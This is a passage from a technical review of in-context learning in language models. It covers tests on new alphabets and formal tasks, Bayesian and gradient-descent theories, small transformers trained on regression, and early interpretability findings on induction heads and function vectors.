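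The models' drop with the new alphabet is stronger evidence than their drop in base 9, because people did not do much worse with the new alphabet. The alphabet therefore doesn't seem to have made the problems much harder for everyone, which suggests that models and people solve them differently.

The difference could still come from something other than analogy. To solve a shuffled problem, a model has to find each letter in an arbitrary list and move along from there, and it could make mistakes in doing so even if it understood the analogy. Lewis and Mitchell's fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), tested this by asking the GPT models for the letter before or after a given one, and they were usually right. But a puzzle can require several such steps, and small error rates compound. These mistakes could therefore still cause some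 loss of accuracy unrelated to analogy, though probably not a very large one.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered that the critics had misunderstood parts of the original test materials, and reported that language models could also generalise to the altered alphabets. The two sides' findings are compatible if success depends on which model is tested and how. One set-up that works shows that models are not confined to the ordinary alphabet, but it doesn't answer the critics' main point, that models handle a new alphabet less easily than people do. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* compares a range of models and still treats the question as open, without assuming that a high-scoring model has a general ability to reason by analogy.

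### Nine formal tasks and up to 100 demonstrations

Wu and colleagues gave instructions in plain English, so their tasks tested understanding the rule and applying it together. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025, revised 2026), de Wynter tried to isolate what models learn from the examples themselves, using artificial data such as strings of arbitrary symbols. The study collected 1.89 million predictions from each of four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE.

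The definition of learning comes from computational learning theory. A learner f sees examples from a distribution P. It has learned the task if its error on a new dataset E is very likely to be small, even when E comes from a different distribution Q over the same kind of input:

Pr[error(f, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. De Wynter argues that in-context learning fits this definition mathematically, because the model's answers depend on the examples in the prompt, but that only experiments can show how well it works. The requirement is stricter than in textbook versions of the theory, which test a learner on the same distribution that supplied its examples.

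Eight of the nine tasks have yes-or-no answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives accuracy averaged across the models, using the prompt style and number of demonstrations that worked best for each task. For two tasks the paper reports two slightly different figures. The last column shows the best result from three conventional machine-learning methods, for the tasks on which de Wynter tested them.

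| Task | Question | Language models (%) | Conventional method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94 | 87 |
| Hamiltonian path | Does the path visit every point in a network exactly once? | 85–89 | |
| Vending machine, checking | Is the stated final balance right? | 81–83 | 84 |
| Parity | Does the string contain an even number of 0s? | 80 | 95 |
| Maze, completing | Do the moves connect two parts of a path? | 77 | |
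| Stack | Do these operations turn one string into the other? | 73 | 72 |
| Maze, solving | Do the moves lead from the start to the exit? | 63 | |
| Reversal | Is the second string the first one backwards? | 61 | 72 |
| Vending machine, calculating | What is the final balance? | 16 | |

de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the examples to detect memorisation, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%. By that measure the models solved pattern matching. They had much more trouble with solving mazes, a task that in theory needs no more powerful a machine. A gap of 31 points between formally similar tasks is hard to square with a general method for learning rules from examples.

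The comparison with conventional methods is weaker evidence against the language models than it looks, because those methods trained on 2,000 examples, while the language models saw at most 100. The best single language model beat the best conventional method on every task where the two were compared, except parity.

#### Number of demonstrations and style of prompt

The study used 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 demonstrations. Accuracy usually peaked at 50 or 100, far more than most people would call a few. Differences between models and between prompt styles shrank as the number of demonstrations grew.

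Some prompts contained only demonstrations. Others added a description of the task, a formal specification of its rules, instructions that the model had improved by trial and error, or worked reasoning steps (chain-of-thought). In the strangest style, "word salad", random words replaced the description. With few examples this did badly, sometimes scoring zero, but with many it came close to the sensible prompts. de Wynter's explanation is that the model weighs the instruction p together with every demonstration πᵢ when it considers an answer Y. In simplified form:

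P(Y | prompt) ∝ P(Y) × P(p | Y) × P(π₁ | Y) × … × P(πₖ | Y)

The instruction contributes one factor however long the prompt is, while each new demonstration contributes another, so in a long prompt the examples dominate.

Part of the early improvement came simply from the models learning the answer format from further examples, much as in the experiments with random labels. de Wynter counted any answer in the wrong format as an error, so accuracy on parity could be 16%, far below guessing, with two demonstrations and no description. Leaving out the badly formatted answers changed the size of several trends.

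The labels also mattered less than one would expect if GPT-4o were learning from them. Its average accuracy was highest when every demonstration had a negative label, even though such examples give very little information about what separates positive cases from negative ones. Most of the prompt styles also described the task, so GPT-4o could often have worked from the description.

#### Shifts in distribution

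To test generalisation, de Wynter changed how the test questions were generated, for instance by varying the size of the mazes. The distance between the distributions of examples and test questions ranged from 0 to 0.85, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. Average accuracy fell as distance increased for all the main prompt styles. The decline was about three times as steep with chain-of-thought as with demonstrations alone, even though chain-of-thought gave the best result on four of the nine tasks. Worked steps seem to have made the models more dependent on test questions resembling the examples.

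de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, "albeit not a robust one", and that it generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited degree, because models pick up statistical regularities in the prompt without fully identifying the underlying rule. The uneven results across similar tasks support this well. The shifts in distribution support it less strongly. The average declines were slight, perhaps partly because a model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. The conventional methods also got worse under the shifts on every task except parity, so in-context learning is not unusual in failing the strict definition.

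In de Wynter's experiments, GPT-4o reached 90% on parity, a task Gwern had failed to teach GPT-3 with demonstrations. De Wynter left out reasoning models because users can't control how they reason, and expects them to score higher but to remain uneven across tasks and sensitive to shifts.

### Rules for random tokens

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) built prompts from randomly chosen tokens. A random sequence of tokens is extremely unlikely to appear in the training data, so a model can't complete it from memory. The experiments mostly used Pythia, a family of base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had saved copies of each model throughout pretraining.

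In the simplest task, the model sees a random sequence, some other tokens, and then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next token. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters did this correctly more than 90% of the time. In a second task, certain tokens determined a line's label. For example, any line containing "Tim" might have the label "gluten". With two such tokens and no distracting ones, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 99.4%, but its score fell to 66.9% when each line contained ten distractors.

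The models can only have learned these arbitrary rules from the prompt, so the rules meet the basic requirement for task learning. But both tasks allow a shortcut, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the same token and copies what came after it.

A third task blocks the shortcut. Each demonstration lists four random words and then repeats the one in a certain position, such as the second. The answer is different every time, so only the rule carries over. Accuracy, in per cent, depended heavily on the position:

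| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 77.8 | 22.4 | 29.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 87.8 | 40.0 | 33.8 | 99.1 |

Choosing one of the four words at random would score 25%. By that baseline, Pythia learned to repeat the first or last word but showed almost no sign of learning to repeat the second. Llama did only a little better in the middle positions.

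Even simple copying depended on the training data. Niu and colleagues could not easily count how often each token appeared, so they estimated its frequency from its position in the tokenizer's list, where common tokens generally come first. Models copied sequences of rarer tokens less accurately, with a correlation of about −0.7 between list position and accuracy in several of the models. This contradicts an earlier claim that models can continue a repeated pattern whatever its elements are. Niu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, which would treat all symbols alike.

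The gap between common and rare tokens shrank early in pretraining, then stopped shrinking, and was similar in all the models large enough to do the task. Niu and colleagues inferred that more scale would not remove it. But their largest Pythia model had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. A gap of this kind also does not show that a model lacks the rule. Someone who doesn't know the Georgian alphabet will make more mistakes copying a line of Georgian than a line of English, even though they understand what copying is.

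### Learning an invented grammar, with and without changing the weights

If a model learns a rule poorly from a prompt, the rule may be too difficult for that model, or the prompt may be a poor way to teach it. To separate these explanations, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught models the same material through prompts and through fine-tuning. They invented grammars that generate strings of symbols and gave each model sample strings, without instructions, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They tested 18 open base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

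The test used new grammatical strings and ungrammatical copies made by adding, deleting or replacing a single token. A model that had learned the grammar should assign higher probability to the grammatical strings. The score is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen grammatical string a higher probability than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

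Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families and 0.77 for Llama 2, but only 0.61 for Pythia and 0.59 for Llama 3. Newer or larger models weren't always better. For most models, fine-tuning also did better than prompting when both used the same number of examples, though for a few of them, including Mistral-7B, prompting came close.

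Since the languages did not exist before the experiment, a score of 0.78 has to reflect something learned from the prompt, though not necessarily the whole grammar. In one of the languages, every string consists of short fragments, such as 9 8 7, 6 4 5 and 1 2 3, ordered by higher-level rules. Changing one token usually breaks a fragment, so a model could often spot the error just from which symbols tend to appear next to each other.

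Ghosh and colleagues then tested the models on related languages with one to five changed rules. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods worked well only on the language closest to the original. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a limit on out-of-distribution generalisation, but it is weak evidence against generality. The models were given neither examples nor a description of the changed rules, so even someone who had learned the first grammar perfectly could not have known the others.

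The choice of symbols affected in-context learning more than the choice of grammar did. How well Qwen-2.5-7B learned the same grammar from its prompt depended on whether the strings used digits, Latin letters or tokens that had barely appeared in its pretraining data, and it did worst with the rare tokens. Fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of symbols, so the model could represent the grammar even in unfamiliar symbols once training had adjusted its weights.

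## Theory and small models trained on known tasks

Even the careful tests on GPT-4 could not prove that a rule was new to it, because base 9 and rearranged chess pieces both appear on the web. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small transformers from scratch on artificial data. They write the program that generates the training data, so they know exactly which tasks the model was trained on and can test it on a new one. For simple tasks, they can also calculate the best possible answer and check how close the model comes. And because the models are small, a research group can train dozens that differ in a single respect, which would be far too expensive with a model the size of GPT-3.

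Two theories have guided most of this work. The first, task recognition, is that a model uses the demonstrations to choose among tasks it learned in training. The second is that it runs a learning algorithm on the demonstrations, which could let it learn tasks it has never seen.

### Choosing among known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for example, usually goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such a document well, a model has to infer its hidden "concept" from the text so far. If a prompt gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", the biography concept fits the examples best, so the model answers "Polish".

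More exactly, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it knows:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The first factor is what each concept predicts. The second is how probable the concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that probability is proportional to the concept's prior (how common it was in training) multiplied by the probability of the demonstrations under that concept.

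Suppose a model knows only two tasks, a familiar one with a prior of 0.9 and a rare one with a prior of 0.1. Each demonstration has a probability of 0.5 under the familiar task and 0.9 under the rare one. After n demonstrations, the probability of the rare task is:

0.1 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ)

| Demonstrations | Familiar task | Rare task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 26% |
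| 4 | 46% | 54% |
| 6 | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% |

Even if the rare task had a prior of one in a million, it would become more probable than the familiar one after 24 demonstrations. But if a task has a prior of zero, its probability stays at zero however many demonstrations the prompt contains, and the model uses whichever known task fits them best.

A few-shot prompt is also unlike ordinary text, since no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that accuracy still approaches the best possible as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, provided each demonstration adds more information about the prompt's concept than these jumps remove. Their proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly, that the prompt's concept is one of the training concepts, and that documents come from hidden Markov models, which are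 random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each step.

A test of the theory used about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, and it also failed when the test prompts came from five new concepts. The theory predicts the second failure because the new concepts have a prior probability of zero, although five training concepts is a very small number to generalise from.

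*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) replaced the infinite number of demonstrations with a finite one. Its guarantee has the same form as de Wynter's definition of learning, except that ε now limits how far the error may exceed the lowest possible error, and δ is again the acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. The number of demonstrations needed grows only polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ. The result requires that the tasks differ enough to tell apart, that text on either side of a line break is roughly independent, and that no token is ever impossible, but it doesn't require hidden Markov models or perfect pretraining. Wies and colleagues concluded that, under these conditions, demonstrations help a model identify a task much more than they teach it one, and cited the experiments with random labels as support.

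This conclusion follows largely from another assumption, that every test task has a prior probability above some fixed positive number. If all the tasks are already in the training mixture, a model only has to identify which one it has been given. The proof shows that recognition is enough to explain efficient few-shot performance on known tasks, but it cannot show that models do no more than recognize tasks.

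### Running a learning algorithm

The rival theory starts from a piece of algebra. Suppose the demonstrations are pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the rule y = w × x, with w unknown. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, begins with a guess for w and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the squared error on the examples. Starting from w = 0 with step size η, the first adjustment gives:

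w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ

The prediction for a new input x is then:

ŷ = w × x = η Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

This is a sum over the demonstrations, in which each label yᵢ counts in proportion to the product of its input and the new one. With the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. An attention step can compute such a sum because it also compares the current position with each earlier one and adds up their contents in proportion to the match. Most problems need more than one gradient step, and further layers can carry out the rest. A transformer could therefore perform gradient descent while processing a prompt, without changing its own weights.

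*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) and *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) worked out weights that would do this for linear problems. The computation matches gradient descent exactly only with linear attention, a simplified version that does not convert match scores into proportions. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proved that transformers can also approximate least squares, which finds the linear rule with the smallest total squared error, and ridge regression, a variant for noisy data that pulls the rule's estimated weights towards zero.

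These proofs show that suitable weights exist but, as Wies and colleagues objected, they don't explain why pretraining on natural text would produce them. Even small models trained only on regression do not follow the constructions closely. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) built a tiny transformer that computes the least-squares answer for a simple problem, then trained others to give the same answer. Some of them mainly used the built solution, but another, unexplained mechanism improved their fit, and one training run may have skipped a key step. A later paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), gives another exact construction. Since several sets of weights can produce the same answers, good predictions alone are not enough to tell which algorithm a model uses.

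### Learning functions that were not in the training data

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers of 9.5 million parameters, about 18,000 times smaller than GPT-3, on prompts made entirely of numbers. For each prompt they drew a new random linear function of 20 inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The prompt listed random inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes this kind of training as learning a learning algorithm, that is, a procedure for finding functions rather than the single function that ordinary training produces.

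Twenty examples are just enough to determine a function with 20 unknown weights, so least squares then makes no error. The transformer's error on new functions was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1.

Memorisation cannot explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million functions, but using the closest of them for each test would have given an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a model on only 10,000 functions, where the closest match would give an error of about 0.5, and this model did nearly as well as the original. Both models must have inferred the weights from the examples in the prompt. This is the clearest evidence so far that a transformer can learn something from demonstrations that was not in its training data, though each new function was of exactly the same kind as the training functions.

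Garg and colleagues got similar results with harder kinds of function, training a separate model for each. Given 100 examples of a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a number), the transformer had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used method for such problems, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when the researchers simplified its inputs. The transformer had an advantage because it had already trained on a huge number of trees of the same depth.

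The learned procedure also worked on some prompts unlike the training ones. When all the example inputs came from one region and the test input from another, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. Changing the size of the inputs raised the error more, to 0.58 when they were tripled and to 0.30 when they were shrunk to a third, whereas least squares would still be exact.

### Data that produce in-context learning

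Every training prompt in these experiments is an exercise in learning from examples, so the models' skill at it is not very surprising. Ordinary text contains few such exercises. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked which features of language might produce the ability anyway.

They used images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight labeled images and then a ninth for the model to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In some sequences, called "bursty", the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also copy its label from the context. The test used two characters absent from the training data, with four examples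 of each, and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random.

Models did better on this test when more training sequences were bursty and when there were more characters, each rarer. Giving each character several possible labels and varying the drawings of it also helped. All these features make memorising labels harder or less useful, and all have counterparts in language. For example, a rare name tends to recur within one article and then disappear, and many words change meaning with context.

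In most of the experiments, models could either learn well from context or remember labels well, but not both. They could do both when character frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which the character of rank r appears in proportion to 1/r^α. With α near 1, models memorised the most common characters and learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on how the model is trained.

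Architecture also mattered, but which design did better depended on the experiment. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never did better than chance on the characters. But they outperformed transformers on Xie and colleagues' artificial text, with 95.8% accuracy in one setting against 84.7% for the largest transformer.

Chan and colleagues present their results as evidence against the view that language models only draw on examples seen in training. The results do show that a model can handle new characters without any training designed for that purpose. But the model had practiced the same kind of task many times on the bursty training sequences, where it could find a similar image earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

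### How many tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment to distinguish recognizing a task from training from learning a new one. They trained transformers on noisy linear functions of eight inputs, with up to 16 examples per prompt, and varied the number of different functions, M, in the training data. Each training prompt used new random inputs, so no prompt was repeated even when its function was.

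There are two ideal solutions. The memorising solution assumes that the function must be one of the M training functions, and averages them according to how well each fits the prompt:

ŵ = Σ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here w⁽ⁱ⁾ holds the weights of training function i, and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian calculation from the two-task example, with M tasks that all have the same prior. It gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The generalising solution allows any linear function, and it is ridge regression:

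ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the example inputs, y contains their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This solution is also Bayesian, but its prior covers every possible linear function instead of M particular ones. The two theories are less opposed than they seem, because the same formula is both a standard learning algorithm and a way to choose among known tasks, if "known" includes every linear function.

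With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers behaved like the memorising solution and did badly on new functions. With more functions, they moved towards ridge regression, which generalises better. The effect of further training reversed between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions (about 16,000 and 33,000). Just below this threshold, training on more prompts made the models more like the memorising solution. Above it, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the memorising solution would have given a lower training loss.

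The threshold is low compared with the number of possible functions, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, reaching about 2¹⁶ for 32 inputs, so a model does not need to see examples near every function it will face. Below the threshold, however, extra training made the models worse at new functions, so more data without more variety can do harm.

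The threshold also depends on the model. It was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² for a smaller transformer, and making that transformer wider or deeper raised it, probably because a larger network can memorise more functions. Widening the standard model did not raise the threshold.

### Far from the training tasks

A new linear function differs only modestly from the functions that a model trained on linear functions has already seen. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested functions that differ more from the training data in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*. They trained transformers on mixtures of two families of functions, such as straight lines and sine waves. Given a few points from a line or a wave, a model trained on both families selected the right one and predicted almost as well as a model trained on that family alone.

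Then they gave it points from the sum of a line and a wave. When one of the two dominated, the model fitted that one reasonably well. When both contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic, even though it could handle each part separately. The model had similar trouble with waves of extreme frequency, though it handled fairly rare frequencies. The waves in training had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5.

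A model that Garg and colleagues trained only on small neural networks could also learn linear functions. This is less of a counterexample than it looks, because these networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined together, so a linear function is close to what the model had already seen. Yadlowsky and colleagues explain one of their own results in a similar way.

In *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) trained models on linear functions, then tested them on linear functions with shifted inputs. Each of the ten input numbers was centred on 0 in training, with a standard deviation of 1, and on 2 or 4 in the tests. Transformers did somewhat worse when the inputs were centred on 2, and could no longer learn from the examples when they were centred on 4. The second test is extreme, since a single training input would exceed 4 only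 about three times in 100,000. But least squares works equally well wherever the inputs lie, so a model that had learned a fully general version of it would have passed. A model's performance on familiar inputs did not predict its rank on unfamiliar ones.

In 2025, *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* used such failures to argue against the algorithm theory. The transformers no longer generalised after a range of shifts in the prompts, which is inconsistent with their running least squares. The study also found that familiar inputs leave a distinctive pattern in the model's internal representations that unfamiliar inputs don't, and that the presence of this pattern correlates closely with low error.

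*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) raises the same problem for gradient descent. In tests on unfamiliar target values, making the targets ten times larger increased a 12-layer transformer's mean squared error by a factor of 100 million. With the same increase, a fixed number of gradient-descent steps starting from zero gives an answer exactly ten times larger, so its squared error grows by a factor of only 100.

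Together these results are compatible with the trained models approximating a textbook algorithm within the range of their training data and failing outside it. They rule out the stronger claim that the models run such an algorithm in a form that works on any numbers. The approximation account also fits Garg and colleagues' results, in which models solved new functions almost perfectly at the usual scale and badly at three times that scale.

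### Generalising on the way to memorising

Raventós and colleagues' result left open why a model would ever learn the generalising solution, since the memorising one has a lower loss on the training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising solution has to store every training task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, while the generalising solution stays the same size. If training favours simple solutions at first and moves to complex ones only after a good deal of evidence, a model will generalise early on and may memorise later.

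They treated a model's prediction as a weighted average of the two:

prediction = P(memorising) × M + P(generalising) × G

M and G are the predictions of the two solutions, and the weights P shift during training. With three adjustable numbers, this formula almost perfectly matched transformers' outputs throughout training on linear regression, labelling noisy items, and guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. It also accounts for models that learn to handle new tasks and then lose the ability, as some of Chan and colleagues' models did. The time before this loss grows faster than linearly with the number of training tasks.

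Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and argue that the generalising solution is an unfinished version of the memorising one. They studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new prompt with all the training prompts, using a fixed measure of similarity. Because the measure is fixed, the method cannot learn features as a neural network does. This makes it simple enough for theory to predict what it learns at each stage.

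As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression goes through three phases. First it learns the average of the training tasks. Next it learns simple relationships between the examples and the answer, which depend only on the average and spread of the training tasks. At this point it comes close to ridge regression and does well on new tasks. Finally it learns finer details that identify the particular training tasks. These pull its answers towards the nearest training task, and its error on new tasks rises again. Turnbull and Simon describe learning to generalise here as "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

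Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on transformers by choosing training tasks whose finer statistics matched those of the whole family. The models took much longer to memorise the tasks, even though the number of tasks stayed the same. They conclude that generalisation depends on how closely the training tasks resemble a random sample from a bell curve, rather than on how many there are. Larger sets of randomly drawn tasks usually match more closely, which would explain why the number of tasks seemed decisive in the earlier experiments.

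It is not settled whether models above Raventós and colleagues' threshold would return to memorising if trained for long enough. Raventós and colleagues trained some of their smaller models for four times as long and saw no such return. However, kernel regression always memorises eventually, and Wurgaft and colleagues' result implies that the return could take far more training than anyone has given such a model.

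### Tasks with a prior of zero

In the Bayesian account, a model can never select a task that was missing from its training. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, accept this but point out that the model may not have to select the whole task at once. Given the prompt that asked for Kenya's capital spelled backwards, for example, a model could first name the capital and then reverse it. Both steps are familiar, even if no training text ever combined them.

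Tong and colleagues prove that the final error is then limited by the accumulated errors of the steps. If ten steps each add at most one percentage point of error, the total is at most about ten points, but a single unreliable step can spoil the result. They take the plan as given and do not explain how a model would find it. Familiarity with the parts was not enough for Yadlowsky and colleagues' model, which could fit lines and waves but not their sums. It had no plan and could not write down intermediate results.

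The same paper deals with instructions that a model has never seen used for the intended task. A speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while in a model's training data it mostly means "undo". If the prompt uses one such instruction throughout, it misleads the model by a fixed amount, while every demonstration adds evidence for the right task. Under the theory's conditions, the error after N demonstrations is at most:

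βe^(−αN) + ε

Here α depends on how easily the demonstrations distinguish the task from its closest alternative, β covers the effects that don't grow with N, including the misleading instruction, and ε is the gap between the real model and an ideal one. If each demonstration has its own unfamiliar instruction, the misleading effects can add up as fast as the evidence. The guarantee also depends on extending the model's probabilities smoothly to instructions that had zero probability in training. The training data cannot determine that extension, so this part of the theory is more speculative than the result about steps.

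### From toy models to language models

The small models show that ordinary training on next-item prediction can produce a transformer that works out a rule it has never seen, so such training can lead to more than recall. Garg and colleagues added that how far large language models do the same is still an open question.

It is much harder to say what counts as a new task for a language model. Raventós and colleagues suggest that their moderate threshold may mean language models can solve many tasks quite unlike their training text. Yadlowsky and colleagues emphasise that in-context learning may depend mainly on how much the training data cover. Both could be right, because the first result concerns new members of a known family and the second concerns functions outside every family in the training data. These cases are easy to tell apart when the tasks are numerical, but nobody has a good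 way to list the families of language tasks, count the tasks or say what lies halfway between two of them.

The numerical results don't transfer either. The threshold of about 2¹⁴ tasks changed with the size of the model, the number of inputs and the training settings, so it can't be used to estimate how many GPT-3 needed. The small models also took real numbers as inputs instead of the tokens a language model takes. When Yadlowsky and colleagues divided the numbers into ranges and treated each range as a token, they could not get the loss to fall significantly.

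Large language models do not follow the Bayesian account strictly. If demonstrations are independent examples of one task, a Bayesian learner should give the same answer whatever their order. But reordering four film reviews changed a GPT-3 model's accuracy from near chance to over 90%, and Xie and colleagues' small transformers were also sensitive to order. A Bayesian learner's current prediction should also equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites other researchers' finding that language models break this rule. The formula is better understood as an approximate description of how common and rare tasks compete than as the calculation a language model performs.

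The small regression models memorised their training tasks and lost generality in a late phase of training, even though they rarely or never saw the same prompt twice. They memorised because the same tasks recurred in new prompts. Web text also repeats common tasks, such as question answering and translation, an enormous number of times. The results on memorisation may therefore be relevant to GPT-3, although it saw less than half of its filtered web text even once.

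## What happens inside the model

Two models can reach the same answer by different computations, and researchers cannot distinguish those computations from test scores alone. If they have a model's weights, they can change one internal quantity while keeping the prompt the same. If the answer changes, that quantity helped cause the original answer.

### Removing heads and copying activity

Each attention head in a layer gives the earlier positions in the text its own set of weights, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the result to the list of numbers at the current position. If h is that list, a the output of one head and m the output of the step that processes each position separately, layer ℓ computes:

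h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Σ a(ℓ, j) + m(ℓ), summed over the heads j

Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one head's contribution. This is called ablation, and it means replacing the head's output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. The average is usually better, since zeros can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the head's function. Removing random heads serves as a control.

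In activation patching, researchers save some of a model's internal numbers from a run on one prompt and replace the corresponding numbers in a run on another prompt with them. If this moves the second run's answer towards the right answer for the first prompt, the copied numbers carried the relevant information.

### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that a simple copying circuit might account for most in-context learning. One of their examples is the opening of *Harry Potter*, which keeps mentioning the Dursleys. The tokenizer splits the name so that it ends in "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, the circuit works like this:

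1. A head in an earlier layer has already given each position information about the token before it, so the position of the first "leys" carries the information that "urs" preceded it.
2. At the new "urs", the induction head matches the current token against this information and puts most of its weight on the earlier "leys".
3. The head copies "leys" forward, which raises its probability as the next token.

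After A B … A, an induction head raises the probability of B. This is far simpler than the gradient descent that theorists have built into small transformers, but the rule is the same whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule can also mislead models, which became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once the heads had formed, because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less accurately, so real networks carry out the rule imperfectly.

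To link these heads to in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same window. Models with a single layer showed neither the jump nor the induction heads, because the circuit needs one layer to feed another. When the researchers let each position directly mix in information from the previous token, one-layer models improved too. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning.

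The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. Other mechanisms that combine layers could have formed at the same time. In the largest model, they found a head that passed the random-token test and matched more abstract patterns. The prompt had lines such as "June lion: 0", "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right type. This looks like a small case of task learning, but we cannot tell from one selected head how common it is.

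*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the removal of induction heads in somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way of using the context.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of the task itself. They gave GPT-J prompts that paired words with their opposites and averaged its activity at the last token. They added this average to the model's activity at one layer while it processed new words without demonstrations. GPT-J gave the opposite 24.3% of the time.

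To find the heads responsible, they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average from intact prompts and recorded how much the correct answer's probability rose. The function vector for a task t is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads, which for GPT-J meant ten out of 448:

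v(t) = Σ ā(t, j), over the selected heads j

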